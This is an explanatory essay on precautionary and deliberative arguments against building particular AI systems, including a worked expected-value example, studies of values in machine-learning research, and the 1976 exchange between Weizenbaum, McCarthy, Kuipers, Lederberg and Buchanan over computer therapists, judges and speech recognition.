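# Arguments for not building particular AI systems, and how AI researchers have answered them

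## Two kinds of argument for not building an AI system

Since the 1970s, critics have argued that nobody should build certain AI systems, or at least not yet. They have objected to computer psychotherapists, weapons that select their own targets, face recognition, software that ranks welfare claimants by risk, very large language models, and machines that might be conscious. These critics have included AI researchers, lawyers, philosophers, campaigners, and people affected by the systems.

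Precautionary critics argue that a system may cause serious or irreversible harm and that its builders have not shown it to be safe. Deliberative critics argue that the people a system affects must decide, through judgement and public reasoning, whether anyone builds it and for what purpose, so it may be right not to build even a safe and accurate system. Proof of safety would therefore answer a purely precautionary objection but not a deliberative one.

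The distinction is analytic, and critics freely mix the two kinds of argument. For instance, the 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause combined warnings of danger with a complaint about who was making the decisions.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary critique borrows from the precautionary principle, which developed in environmental law. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, traces the principle from the first international environmental initiatives of the 1970s, through the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* of the 1980s, to the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992. More states, including the United States, have accepted the Rio wording than any other version. Under Principle 15, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective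 measures against environmental degradation.

The principle applies only when the possible harm is grave or permanent and scientists are uncertain how likely it is, so uncertainty about a minor harm is not enough.

Read literally, the Rio text is a weak version of precaution, because it removes one excuse for inaction but leaves open who must prove what. The strong version reverses the usual burden of proof. The maker of a new product has to show that it does no harm, rather than opponents having to show that it does, and the product is held back if nobody knows. Holbrook and Briggle's *Knowledge kills action* compares this to treating a technology as guilty until proven innocent. It contrasts this with the "proactionary principle", which the futurist Max More and others devised in 2004 and which presumes innocence, letting people try a technology and learn about its effects along the way.

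Their example is hydraulic fracturing for gas. New York imposed a moratorium (a halt to an activity, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met) while it studied the effects. Texas and Pennsylvania let drilling go ahead and dealt with problems as they came up. Holbrook and Briggle think that acting too soon creates avoidable harm and acting too late forfeits benefits, and they doubt that anyone can make the decision just by applying either principle.

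Stirling, who broadly defends precaution, thinks the idea of a single burden of proof is too simple. He separates how strong the evidence must be, what level of proof suffices, who has to do the persuading and who pays for the analysis. In AI, these matters can easily be split between different parties. For example, a developer might pay for the safety tests while a regulator decides what score is good enough.

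The precautionary principle supports acting before the evidence is complete, but anyone who uses it to argue for a halt must also explain why milder measures won't do, usually by claiming that they would fail or come too late. Stirling's list of precautionary measures includes stricter standards, containment, licences, monitoring, labels, liability rules and compensation schemes. He insists that precaution steers innovation more than it stops it, since restricting nuclear power, for example, helps renewables.

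The same gap appears when lawyers apply the principle to AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act against the possibility that AI causes human extinction. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely extinction is, and that the principle's exact legal scope is disputed. Even if they are right about the law, the duty they derive is to regulate AI, which a state might do without prohibiting any system.

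Precaution also depends on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew about a century ago. An insurer with long records faces risk in the strict sense, because it knows what can happen and how often. Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for assigning them probabilities. Stirling adds two further conditions. Under ambiguity, people disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm, and they may still disagree after the event. Under ignorance, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. One of his examples is damage to the ozone layer, where the mechanism itself came as a surprise.

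Conventional risk assessment multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, so it suits only situations like an insurer's, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Developers come close to this with a spam filter that has years of error logs, but not with a general-purpose model whose abilities they are still discovering after training.

### Ends, deciders and values without a common scale

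Precaution begins to overlap with deliberation when the meaning of harm is ambiguous. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, observes that much of the controversy over genetically modified crops was about what counted as harm, rather than how likely an agreed harm was. Toxicology results could inform this dispute but not settle it, because some people understood harm in terms of human health or ecology, and others in terms of rural livelihoods, local food cultures or control over intellectual property.

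Some critics of AI ask whether a system's purpose is worth pursuing. Engineers usually take the purpose as given and look for the best way to achieve it. Joseph Weizenbaum objected to the purpose of computer psychotherapists in 1976, and making the program more skilful would not have answered his objection.

Other critics ask who decides. Stirling says that officials like to ask some questions about a new technology (how much, how fast, how costly) but tend to avoid others ("which way?", "who says?" and "why?"). He argues that technologies can develop in different directions, and that a society that commits to one makes the others harder to pursue later. That choice is political even when the people making it regard it as technical.

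Another argument is that the values at stake share no common scale. If a system makes a public office faster but leaves citizens less able to argue with its decisions, there is no common unit for weighing the gain against the loss. Stirling supports this with a result from rational choice theory, evidently Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of merging individual rankings of three or more options into one social ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem is narrower than his claim because it applies only to rankings. Analysts can avoid it if they are willing to compare how strongly different people care, as cost-benefit analysts do by pricing everything in money. But choosing how to make that comparison is itself a value judgement, so a weaker form of the critic's point still holds.

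Stirling would resist drawing a sharp line between the two critiques. He treats the precautionary principle as a prompt to look more widely, rather than as a self-sufficient decision rule. That means considering more options and more kinds of knowledge, examining claimed benefits as hard as alleged risks, and considering the interests of everyone who stands to be affected. Precaution done properly opens a choice to deliberation. The distinction is still useful for working out what would satisfy a particular critic, and the two critiques can lead to opposite conclusions, since a public that has deliberated may accept a danger that a precautionary critic would refuse.

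AI researchers discussed the question in similar terms in January 2020, at a Barcelona conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, the abstract for a plenary session there, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) linked the choice of research problems to how people collectively decide which technologies their societies need and want. They asked whether people who refuse a technology want to end it or only delay it until rules exist. They also noted that an engineer who flags a project as unacceptable typically has no say in whether it goes ahead.

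The technology industry was closely involved in ACM FAT*'s 2020 session *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*. Four of the five organisers worked at Microsoft Research, and the programme lists speakers from Facebook, Google's Jigsaw unit, Accenture and OpenAI alongside academics. The organisers nonetheless said they held the session partly because the problem is "so infrequently discussed".

Both critiques often come with a simpler one, the functionality objection, which holds that nobody should build a system that cannot do what its makers claim. For example, if a decent test shows that software for scoring job applicants from a short video produces scores unrelated to how people later perform, a critic can object to it without estimating the odds of catastrophe or convening a public inquiry.

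That makes the functionality objection the easiest of the three to make, but also the easiest to answer, because the vendor can release a better version. AI improves so quickly that this may take only a year or two. A critic who argued only that the software fails then has no argument left, even if their real worry was always about employers judging people by their faces.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can build a system that is certain to bring a benefit of 100 but may also cause a harm of 10,000. Informed people put the probability of that harm, *p*, anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, and no available evidence narrows the range. The expected net value is 100 − 10,000*p*.

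| Probability of harm | Expected harm | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | +90 |
| 1% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | −900 |

Someone who maximises expected value builds the system if *p* is below 1% and does not build it if *p* is above 1%. This rule needs a single figure for *p*, but the estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, and three analysts who could each claim to be neutral would get different results from that range. The first treats every value in the range as equally likely, which gives an average probability of 5.05% and a net value of −405. The second treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, which seems just as natural when the estimates span two of them, and gets an average of about 2.15% and a net value of about −115. The third takes the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, which is exactly 1%, and gets a net value of zero.

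Expected-value reasoning also takes into account the value of learning more before building, so it is less hasty than its critics sometimes suppose. Suppose a study would reveal *p* exactly before anyone built anything. The maximiser would then go ahead only if *p* were below 1%. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, *p* is below 1% half the time, with an average gain of about 61, so the study is worth about 30. If every value is equally likely, *p* is below 1% one time in eleven, with an average gain of 45, so the study is worth only about 4.

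The main objection is that the method needs numbers nobody has. Its defenders answer that anyone who decides is implicitly assuming such numbers, since a company that builds for the expected benefit is acting as if *p* were below 1%, whatever it says. Stirling accepts that people can always assign subjective probabilities, but he objects that under uncertainty these do not combine into one objective figure, and that publishing one gives a false impression of confidence. In the example, the result depends more on how the analyst averages than on anything known about the system.

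A precautionary critic looks at the top of the range and at the size of the loss. Suppose that a safeguard costs 20 and cuts the probability of harm by nine tenths. The expected net value would then run from +79 to −20. Under the weak version of the critic's argument, the company may not skip the safeguard just because nobody has shown *p* to be high. The strong version requires the company to demonstrate that *p* lies below some agreed ceiling, say 1%, before building. Until it does, the possibility of +90 carries no weight, because missing evidence counts against the builder.

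But the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including delay. Suppose the system detects epidemics early, and going without it also carries a small, unmeasured chance of a loss of 10,000. A rule against any option that might end in disaster then forbids both building the system and waiting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known proponent of this objection. Stirling replies that the principle applies equally to all options, including doing nothing, and that anyone who invokes it against only one is misusing it. That is a fair answer, but it means that when every option carries a grave and uncertain threat, the principle gives a reason to compare them carefully without determining which to choose.

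A deliberative critic begins by questioning the numbers themselves. The critic asks who receives the 100 and who would suffer the 10,000, since the company and its customers may benefit while the harm falls on people who have never heard of the system. The critic also asks whether the 10,000 includes lost privacy, how that loss is converted into the same units, and why the choice is between this system and nothing. Most of these questions would remain even if *p* were zero. A public body that had worked through them might reject the system at +90, or accept an expected loss for the sake of something the scale leaves out.

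This kind of deliberation may never end, and someone may capture it. While it continues, the company either builds the system or doesn't, and anyone who prefers that default has a motive to prolong the discussion. Stirling also worries about capture. Some sponsors of public consultation only want to win acceptance for a decision they have already made, and a procedure that pushes participants towards consensus can close off alternatives as firmly as a narrow risk assessment. He wants consultations to map the alternatives and their political implications, and to leave the decision openly to politics. He also proposes a screening stage that sends simple cases to ordinary risk assessment and only uncertain or contested ones to slower procedures. Screening would reduce the number of long deliberations, but it provides no rule for when to end one.

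### How AI researchers hear an objection

An optimisation-centred research culture defines problems as measurable objectives and counts improvement on them as progress. Its merits are that anyone can check whether a score went up, and that an unknown student with a better method can beat a famous professor. Researchers in such a culture know how to respond to the criticism that their estimate of *p* is too low, but they have much more difficulty with the criticism that they had no right to choose the scale.

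Philip Agre, who took a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, described from his own experience how AI researchers responded to criticism. When he raised philosophical doubts about the field's basic ideas, colleagues replied that if his alternative was so good, he would use it to write programs that outperformed everyone else's, and then they would believe him. Some held that the only legitimate criticism of another researcher's system was a better system. Critics who objected to formalising human activity at all seemed to them to prefer vagueness. Agre did not accuse anyone of bad faith, but he came to think that the challenge, though apparently fair, was close to impossible to meet, because critics had to express their disagreement with the field's language in that same language.

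Agre's own work shows how the field tends to accept a new technique more readily than the criticism behind it. He and his fellow student David Chapman rejected the doctrine that people act by first drawing up plans and then executing them. They supported their argument with Pengi, a program Chapman wrote that played a video game by improvising from moment to moment. Other researchers cited the Pengi paper extensively. Military funders were by then interested in autonomous battlefield robots, and "reactive planning" soon became an accepted technical topic.

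Agre's remedy was what he called a critical technical practice, in which researchers build systems while also critiquing the assumptions behind that work. Masis (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, argues that Agre's attempt to turn Martin Heidegger's philosophy into working programs reached an impasse, and that his lasting contribution was pressing technical people to examine their premises.

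Agre's story is one person's recollection, mostly of one laboratory, in a period when AI meant logic and planning more than learning from data. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the later field in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, using the 100 most-cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property that the writers presented as desirable, arriving at 59 values.

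Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. The annotators had set out to look for ethical principles and user rights, but found no mention of autonomy, justice or respect for persons in any paper. The researchers mentioned no societal need for their work in 68 papers, and made a rigorous case for one in only four. Ninety-eight papers contained nothing about possible negative effects, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it.

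Pairs of annotators independently read 40% of the papers. They agreed on individual values 87% of the time, but their agreement on values per paper was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Kappa was higher for the ratings of societal need (0.60) and negative effects (0.79). The finding that papers rarely mention harm is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage for any one value.

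The meaning of the silence is more debatable. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous papers because such papers set the tone, and the newest dates from 2019. Conference papers also reflect what researchers expect reviewers to reward, which may differ from what the researchers care about. Someone who proves a theorem about convergence rates may worry a good deal about surveillance but see no place for it in a short paper. This seriously weakens the silence as evidence about individual researchers, but less so as evidence about research culture, because the lack of a place for such worries is part of that culture.

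No one appears to have repeated the study exactly, but Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended it to 226,600 abstracts published in 86 venues between 2013 and 2022. They hand-labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values, used them to build word-list classifiers, and ran these on all the abstracts. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. This agrees with the earlier result, and the new sample was far larger and less selective. Mentions of seven of the ten values rose in the AI subfields over the decade.

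For the extension, Jiang and colleagues looked only at abstracts and did not code separately for discussion of possible harm, so their data contain no figure comparable to the 98%. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling and warned that it favours values that are easy to spot in the wording. A word list is more likely to miss an allusion to justice than a claim of higher accuracy.

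### Why a safety score does not settle the matter

A culture of this kind would naturally respond by adding safety to its list of objectives and optimising that too. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot supply the criterion for safety, because "safe" is vague in the way "heap" is. If you remove sand from a heap one grain at a time, no single removal seems to stop it being a heap. Philosophers explain such vagueness in different ways, and Dobbe and colleagues match each explanation to a school of thought about AI.

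Epistemicists believe that there is a sharp boundary but people do not know where it is. The counterpart in AI is research on value alignment, such as Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour is sometimes too sparse to learn from, and that watching people closely enough to learn their preferences may amount to surveillance.

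Ontic incomparabilists hold that no such boundary exists in the world and that there is no objective reason to prefer one way of drawing it to another. Their allies in AI are pluralists about value, who typically respond to a bad specification by refusing it outright. Some have likened face recognition to plutonium. Refusal alone may not lead to anything more just, and Dobbe and colleagues treat this as an open question.

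Semantic indeterminists hold that the boundary of a vague term lies wherever a community of speakers agrees to put it. Researchers on algorithmic fairness take a similar approach, with many competing definitions and tools for measuring bias. But machine-learning specialists use "fairness" differently from people outside the field, so agreement within one community doesn't resolve the wider disagreement.

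Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's notion of parity for their own proposal. Two options are on a par when they matter to a comparable degree but in such different ways that neither is better and they are not equal either. Slightly improving one does not make it the better option, as it would if they were equal. A more accurate system and one whose decisions people can more easily contest might be on a par. Dobbe and colleagues call such situations hard choices, and hold that people have to deliberate before the options can be placed on a single scale. Chang was considering one person's choice. When the choice involves many people with unequal power, it becomes political, and dissent becomes useful as a sign that something is wrong with the specification.

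An engineer may reply that a working specification must eventually contain a number. Dobbe and colleagues do not deny this, because by their definition deliberation makes the options technically commensurable. They disagree with advocates of optimisation about who decides how to weigh the options against each other, and whether the people affected can revisit that decision later. Their conceptual argument identifies a gap that formal methods leave, but it does not show that deliberation fills the gap well.

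### Replies and effects

When critics have called on AI researchers and companies not to build something, the replies have mostly taken one of six forms, often several at once:

- They dispute the estimate. The probability of harm is nearer 0.1% than 10%, or the harm itself is smaller than critics think.
- They turn the objection into a technical task, and set about reducing the error, the bias or the danger. This suits a functionality objection best and a deliberative one least.
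- They say that someone else will build it, so that holding back forfeits the benefit and leaves the harm as likely as before.
- They question the critic's standing, as a person who does not understand the technology or has something to gain.
- They pass the decision to another body, such as a regulator, an ethics board, a legislature or the customer.
- They stop. Stopping before a proposed system exists is non-development, and giving up one already under construction or in use is abandonment.

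What changes afterwards is a separate matter from what anyone replies. A company can concede an argument in public and carry on, or dismiss it and quietly drop the product. Effects can appear in four places:

- Words: the terms in which researchers and companies describe their work, including any account they give of its possible harms.
- Rules: laws, procurement conditions, company policies and the requirements that conferences and journals place on papers.
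- Money and people: which projects attract funding and contracts, and who joins, leaves or loses a job over them.
- What is built: whether the system comes to exist, in what form, and whether anyone uses it.

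## Weizenbaum's case against computer therapists and speech recognition, 1976

Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It combined a general language analyser with a script, a set of rules for playing one role. The script that became famous, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers. Such therapists are fairly easy to imitate because they draw patients out largely by reflecting their statements back to them. When one woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program changed the pronouns and returned her sentence. When she mentioned her mother, it asked about her family.

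In the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the magazine *Computers and People* (1976) reprinted in April, Weizenbaum described three reactions that had shocked him. One was that some practising psychiatrists thought DOCTOR could become an almost fully automatic form of therapy. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote that hospitals short of therapists might one day use such a system to treat several hundred patients an hour, with human therapists helping to design and run it. They described a human therapist as an information processor with a set of decision rules. Weizenbaum had assumed that therapists help by entering into a patient's experience, and he wondered what psychiatrists believed they were doing when they treated patients if they could describe therapy this way.

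People also confided in ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested looking through a night's conversations, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Many thought ELIZA was a general solution to the problem of making computers understand language, although Weizenbaum had tried to say in his paper that no general solution was possible.

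Weizenbaum drew a broad conclusion from these anecdotes, writing that a few minutes with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in quite normal people. But his secretary knew she was typing to a program, and her wish for privacy doesn't show that she was deluded, since people also want privacy for their diaries.

### From calculation to judgement

Weizenbaum also argued in the book that modern societies had come to equate being rational with being logical, and so treated every human dilemma as a puzzle with a technical solution. He called this the imperialism of instrumental reason. Instrumental reason looks for the best means to an end without examining the end itself. The University of St Andrews' lecture slide *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells one of his examples, in which scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral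 objection was enough, so they offered the military an alternative, the widespread use of land mines.

His argument about computers can be set out in five steps:

1. Deciding is calculation. Once someone has fixed the aims and the measure of success, a procedure can find the best option, and a computer can carry it out.
2. Choosing is an act of judgement. As the Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the distinction, judgement takes in things with no mathematical form, such as emotions.
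3. People acquire judgement by living among other people. A computer would learn about the world in a different way, so its intelligence would stay alien to some human concerns, however powerful it became.
4. Some work, including a judge's and a therapist's, depends on exactly this kind of judgement.
5. Computers therefore ought not to do that work, even if someone can make them do it.

Weizenbaum's main claim, stated in his preface, was that computers ought not to do certain tasks, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". He criticised the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known sceptic about AI at the time, for arguing only about what computers can and cannot do. Even if computers could imitate people in every respect, Weizenbaum wrote, it would still be urgent to ask what place they should have.

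But the third step is a claim about what computers cannot do. Weizenbaum was combining two arguments for the same conclusion. The first is that a machine lacks the understanding needed to judge or heal. The second is that certain human relationships lose their value when a machine replaces one of the people, however much the machine understands. A good enough machine would disprove the first argument but wouldn't affect the second. Weizenbaum rarely separated the two, so his critics could choose which one to answer.

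### The projects he rejected

Weizenbaum argued that scientists should refuse two kinds of work, and Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes his wording for both. The first is projects that ought to disgust "every civilized person". The second is projects that will obviously have irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee.

Weizenbaum's example of a disgusting project was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, which he called an attack on life itself. His objection is closer to a deliberative argument, because it concerns what is worth doing at all. It is not precautionary, since making the connection safer would not have answered it. But an appeal to disgust gives people who don't feel it little to deliberate about.

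Weizenbaum put computer psychotherapy in the same category, along with any other project that would substitute a computer for a person in a role calling for respect, understanding and love. He said Colby's proposal was immoral whether or not it was feasible. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he added that machine therapy would change people's idea of what a human being is and do far too much harm to human culture. He compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, which "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. He said a surgeon has to regard the patient as an object while cutting, but should not entirely lose sight of the whole person. He thought patients should never be led to see themselves as objects, and feared that computer therapy would necessarily do this.

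Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapists is therefore mainly deliberative, but it includes a prediction of harm. Researchers could test part of that prediction by asking patients how they think of themselves before and after treatment, though they could hardly test the effect on a whole culture.

Weizenbaum's argument about judges was a reply to John McCarthy, who headed Stanford's AI laboratory and had given the field its name. McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He wrote that a computer might reach correct verdicts in some cases, but always on a basis that no human being should accept. He had given a more practical reason in 1972, in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*. When a machine gives a ruling, no human being is responsible for it, and there is "no basis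 on which one can challenge" it. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* adds battlefield planning to the list, and explains that Weizenbaum was especially worried because large AI programs are incomprehensible. Someone may know how a chess computer works in general without knowing why it made a particular move.

Weizenbaum's objection about responsibility is deliberative, and it is the easiest of his reasons to turn into a rule. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against them. If a program replaced the judge and nobody had to answer for its output, the defendant would lose this ability, even if the program were very accurate.

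Weizenbaum's case against automatic speech recognition was largely precautionary. He argued that scientists should not pursue an application with irreversible and unforeseeable side effects unless someone could show that it met a pressing human need that could not readily be met in another way. This condition puts the burden of proof on the builder, as the strong version of the precautionary principle does, and requires proof of need as well as safety.

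Weizenbaum also argued against speech recognition. The University of St Andrews' *And finally …* lists his reasons: the system might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and listening machines could monitor telephones. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was the project's main sponsor, and he believed it saw the work as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield. To support his concern about monitoring, he cited press reports from August 1975 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorting it by computer. The reports said telephone calls were not included, and Weizenbaum inferred that this was only because computers could not yet understand speech.

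### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy called his review "An Unreasonable Book". He sent a draft round over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in the spring of 1976, and Weizenbaum answered it on 16 April. In the draft, McCarthy reduced the book to five main points:

- Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans.
- There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do.
- Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and of life.
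- Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge.
- Certain people and institutions are bad.

Weizenbaum accepted only the second point without correction. Against the first, he quoted his own book, which said he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer could attain in principle. He had said that its intelligence would be alien, not that it would be weak. On the third, he replied that any system of thought, including science, gives an impoverished view of life when people treat it as the only legitimate one. On the fourth, he asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know who his father was. On the fifth, he said that he would call very few people bad, such as Hitler and Himmler, but that he thought the Defense Department was bad on the whole.

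Two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) conceded the point about fathers and tried a narrower claim, that science is the main reliable source of general knowledge, though he admitted he was not satisfied with this either. He also agreed to drop or rewrite a sentence linking the book to the new left, which Weizenbaum had compared to calling someone a "commie". In the published review, he changed the first main point to whether computers could reason usefully about human affairs. This was closer to what Weizenbaum had written, but it still began with what computers cannot do.

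McCarthy partly answered the claim about what computers ought to do. He saw that Weizenbaum was calling some research obscene, which is a different complaint from calling it dangerous or unworkable. He agreed that computers should not do things that nobody should do, but he thought a therapy program that cured people would be a good thing. He proposed debating whether it was immoral to try to build one, "assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side-effects". He did not support any existing candidate, and thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature until people understood mental processes better.

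McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. If "cure" is defined that broadly, the damage counts against the treatment, and a good enough test would detect it. Weizenbaum also said that machine therapy could not cure anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word. Both men therefore accepted that a treatment can relieve symptoms and still fail. McCarthy wanted to improve the measure of success and then run the test, while Weizenbaum thought he already knew that no machine could pass, though he could not say how anyone would check.

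Weizenbaum argued that computers can never understand people because their experience is too different. McCarthy replied that people who are both deaf and blind come to see the world much as others do, despite very different sensory experience. The example is weaker than he supposed, since a deaf and blind person still has a human body and a family, but it was a fair challenge to Weizenbaum's claim that computers are necessarily alien.

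McCarthy also warned that once people regarded Colby's work as obscene, many of them would start to ask how to prevent it. He thought the technology assessment movement was already trying to gain a veto over science. He asked Weizenbaum to define obscenity and to explain how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not committing it.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy was still arguing mostly about capability. He placed no limit on how well a program might eventually understand human affairs, and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever travel to other galaxies. If people came to trust some program too much, he expected events to correct them rudely. This answer addresses programs that make mistakes, because mistakes show up, but not Weizenbaum's fear that patients would be content with computer therapy.

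### Kuipers, Lederberg and Buchanan

McCarthy collected comments on the book from other people, some of whom were more patient with it than he was. Benjamin Kuipers, of MIT's AI laboratory, had attended a short seminar with Weizenbaum. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Kuipers tried to restate the book's good points without what he called its "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations".

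He agreed that a scientist's methods capture only one aspect of what the scientist studies, and that nobody can derive values from descriptions alone. He insisted that a human being must be responsible for anything a machine does, at least until someone can say what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. He also thought AI researchers should avoid encouraging the belief that a person is "only a machine", because that belief might weaken people's sense of what they owe each other.

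He agreed with Weizenbaum that computers should not be therapists or judges, but for a different reason. He argued that an enormous cultural gulf would separate even an intelligent computer from humans, and that social scientists could say how much common culture a psychiatrist or judge needs to share with the people they deal with. He therefore considered computers unsuitable for these roles "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment". This made the objection respectable among AI researchers, but also temporary, because it lapses as soon as someone builds a computer that has absorbed enough human culture.

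Kuipers was less convincing about Weizenbaum's fear that programmers without a theory would produce intelligent programs that nobody understood. He thought it exceedingly unlikely that anyone could solve such hard problems without a deep theory. Language models have since learned to do much of what Kuipers had in mind from enormous amounts of text, and their developers still cannot fully explain how they work.

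Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, wrote a review for the *New York Times* and circulated it over the network. He found one of Weizenbaum's arguments persuasive: understanding people takes a lifetime of being human, "in a word, of having shared love". It was neither likely nor desirable that machines would have that experience, so some things would remain uniquely human. But he thought Weizenbaum went too far in suggesting that the human brain was fundamentally incomprehensible. Biologists had once said similar things about heredity, which Lederberg thought had delayed the discovery of the structure of DNA. He also rejected the suggestion that a mechanical view of human beings leads to tyranny, since the Nazis had firmly believed that life had a special vital force and that they had more than their share of it.

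Lederberg's most useful contribution was a paragraph on psychotherapy. He added it in the revised *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, after sending McCarthy an earlier version in March, in *Weizenbaum book* (1976). He asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them got something out of the dialogue "well knowing that they are at best talking to themselves". He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that such a program helped at a reasonable cost. Nobody had better than anecdotal answers, so he was sceptical but would not dismiss the idea. He thought patients do most of the work in therapy themselves, and that a machine might help them the way a book does.

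He accepted the danger Weizenbaum had described in speech recognition, which might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible and end the telephone's usefulness for private conversation. But speech recognition might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in being able to tell which innovations were dangerous, and remarked that people could still argue about the case against Gutenberg.

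Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on programs that gave expert advice in chemistry and medicine, examined the logic of Weizenbaum's argument most closely. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) reduces the book to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be described in a language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of and empathy for human problems.

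He doubted that the first premise was as simple as it looked, because people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous units, for example when they vote. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that anyone helped by something that does not fully understand them is being treated as less than a whole person. By that standard, many human doctors treat their patients as less than whole people. And if Buchanan's version is accurate, the conclusion depends on what computers can understand, although Weizenbaum had said it did not. A defender of Weizenbaum would have to drop the second premise and argue that some relationships need a person on both sides. The book contains material for that argument, but Weizenbaum never set it out in full.

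Buchanan preferred a division of labour between people and machines, an idea he found in the work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He argued that managers who understand the basis for a program's decisions, and are able and willing to override it, are much less dangerous than those who simply obey. Programs are also safer, whoever uses them, if they can show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. He turned this into a list of research problems, such as how a program can give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output. His was the most constructive of the four replies. It at least partly answers Weizenbaum's worry about judges, since a person who understands a recommendation can be asked to defend it. It doesn't address Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapists, which was that the patient would not be dealing with another human being.

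Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan in September that Buchanan's review was deep enough to deserve a carefully written answer, but that he would not have time to write one. So he replied at length to McCarthy's review, which had made him angry, but not to Buchanan's, which contained the strongest criticism. Stanford was then preparing to print the reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan with Weizenbaum's response to McCarthy. Lederberg noted in *Weizenbaum book reviews* (1976) that people had already discussed the reviews widely over the networks.

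### Whether anyone could apply the line

Buchanan found Weizenbaum's guidelines "certainly incomplete". Research on energy, transport, communication and almost anything else of interest for the next century has side effects that nobody can foresee, and somebody could use most of it to attack life. Weizenbaum's extra condition about pressing human need narrows the rule, but people disagree about needs as well. Disgust is no more reliable as a test. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes in paralysed people's brains to let them move a cursor by trying to move a hand, a technique first developed in monkeys. Some people object to the animal experiments, but few now regard connecting a brain to a computer as obscene in itself.

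Weizenbaum might have said that he never meant to supply a rule. He wrote that his judgements had no moral force except on himself, and he wanted scientists to find the courage to refuse when an inner voice told them to. He did not think people needed experts to tell them what was right. Buchanan replied that we don't know what another person's conscience says, so "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted". McCarthy thought such a vague standard attracts would-be priests who offer to apply it for everyone else.

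The disagreement was sharpest over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had halted some of these experiments in 1974 as a precaution, because they feared that something infectious might escape from a laboratory. Weizenbaum thought that the duty to stop treating life as an object was reason enough, and asked why anyone should have to explain it. Buchanan was dismayed, and asked how the public and its representatives could make informed decisions if scientists didn't give reasons for stopping or continuing their work.

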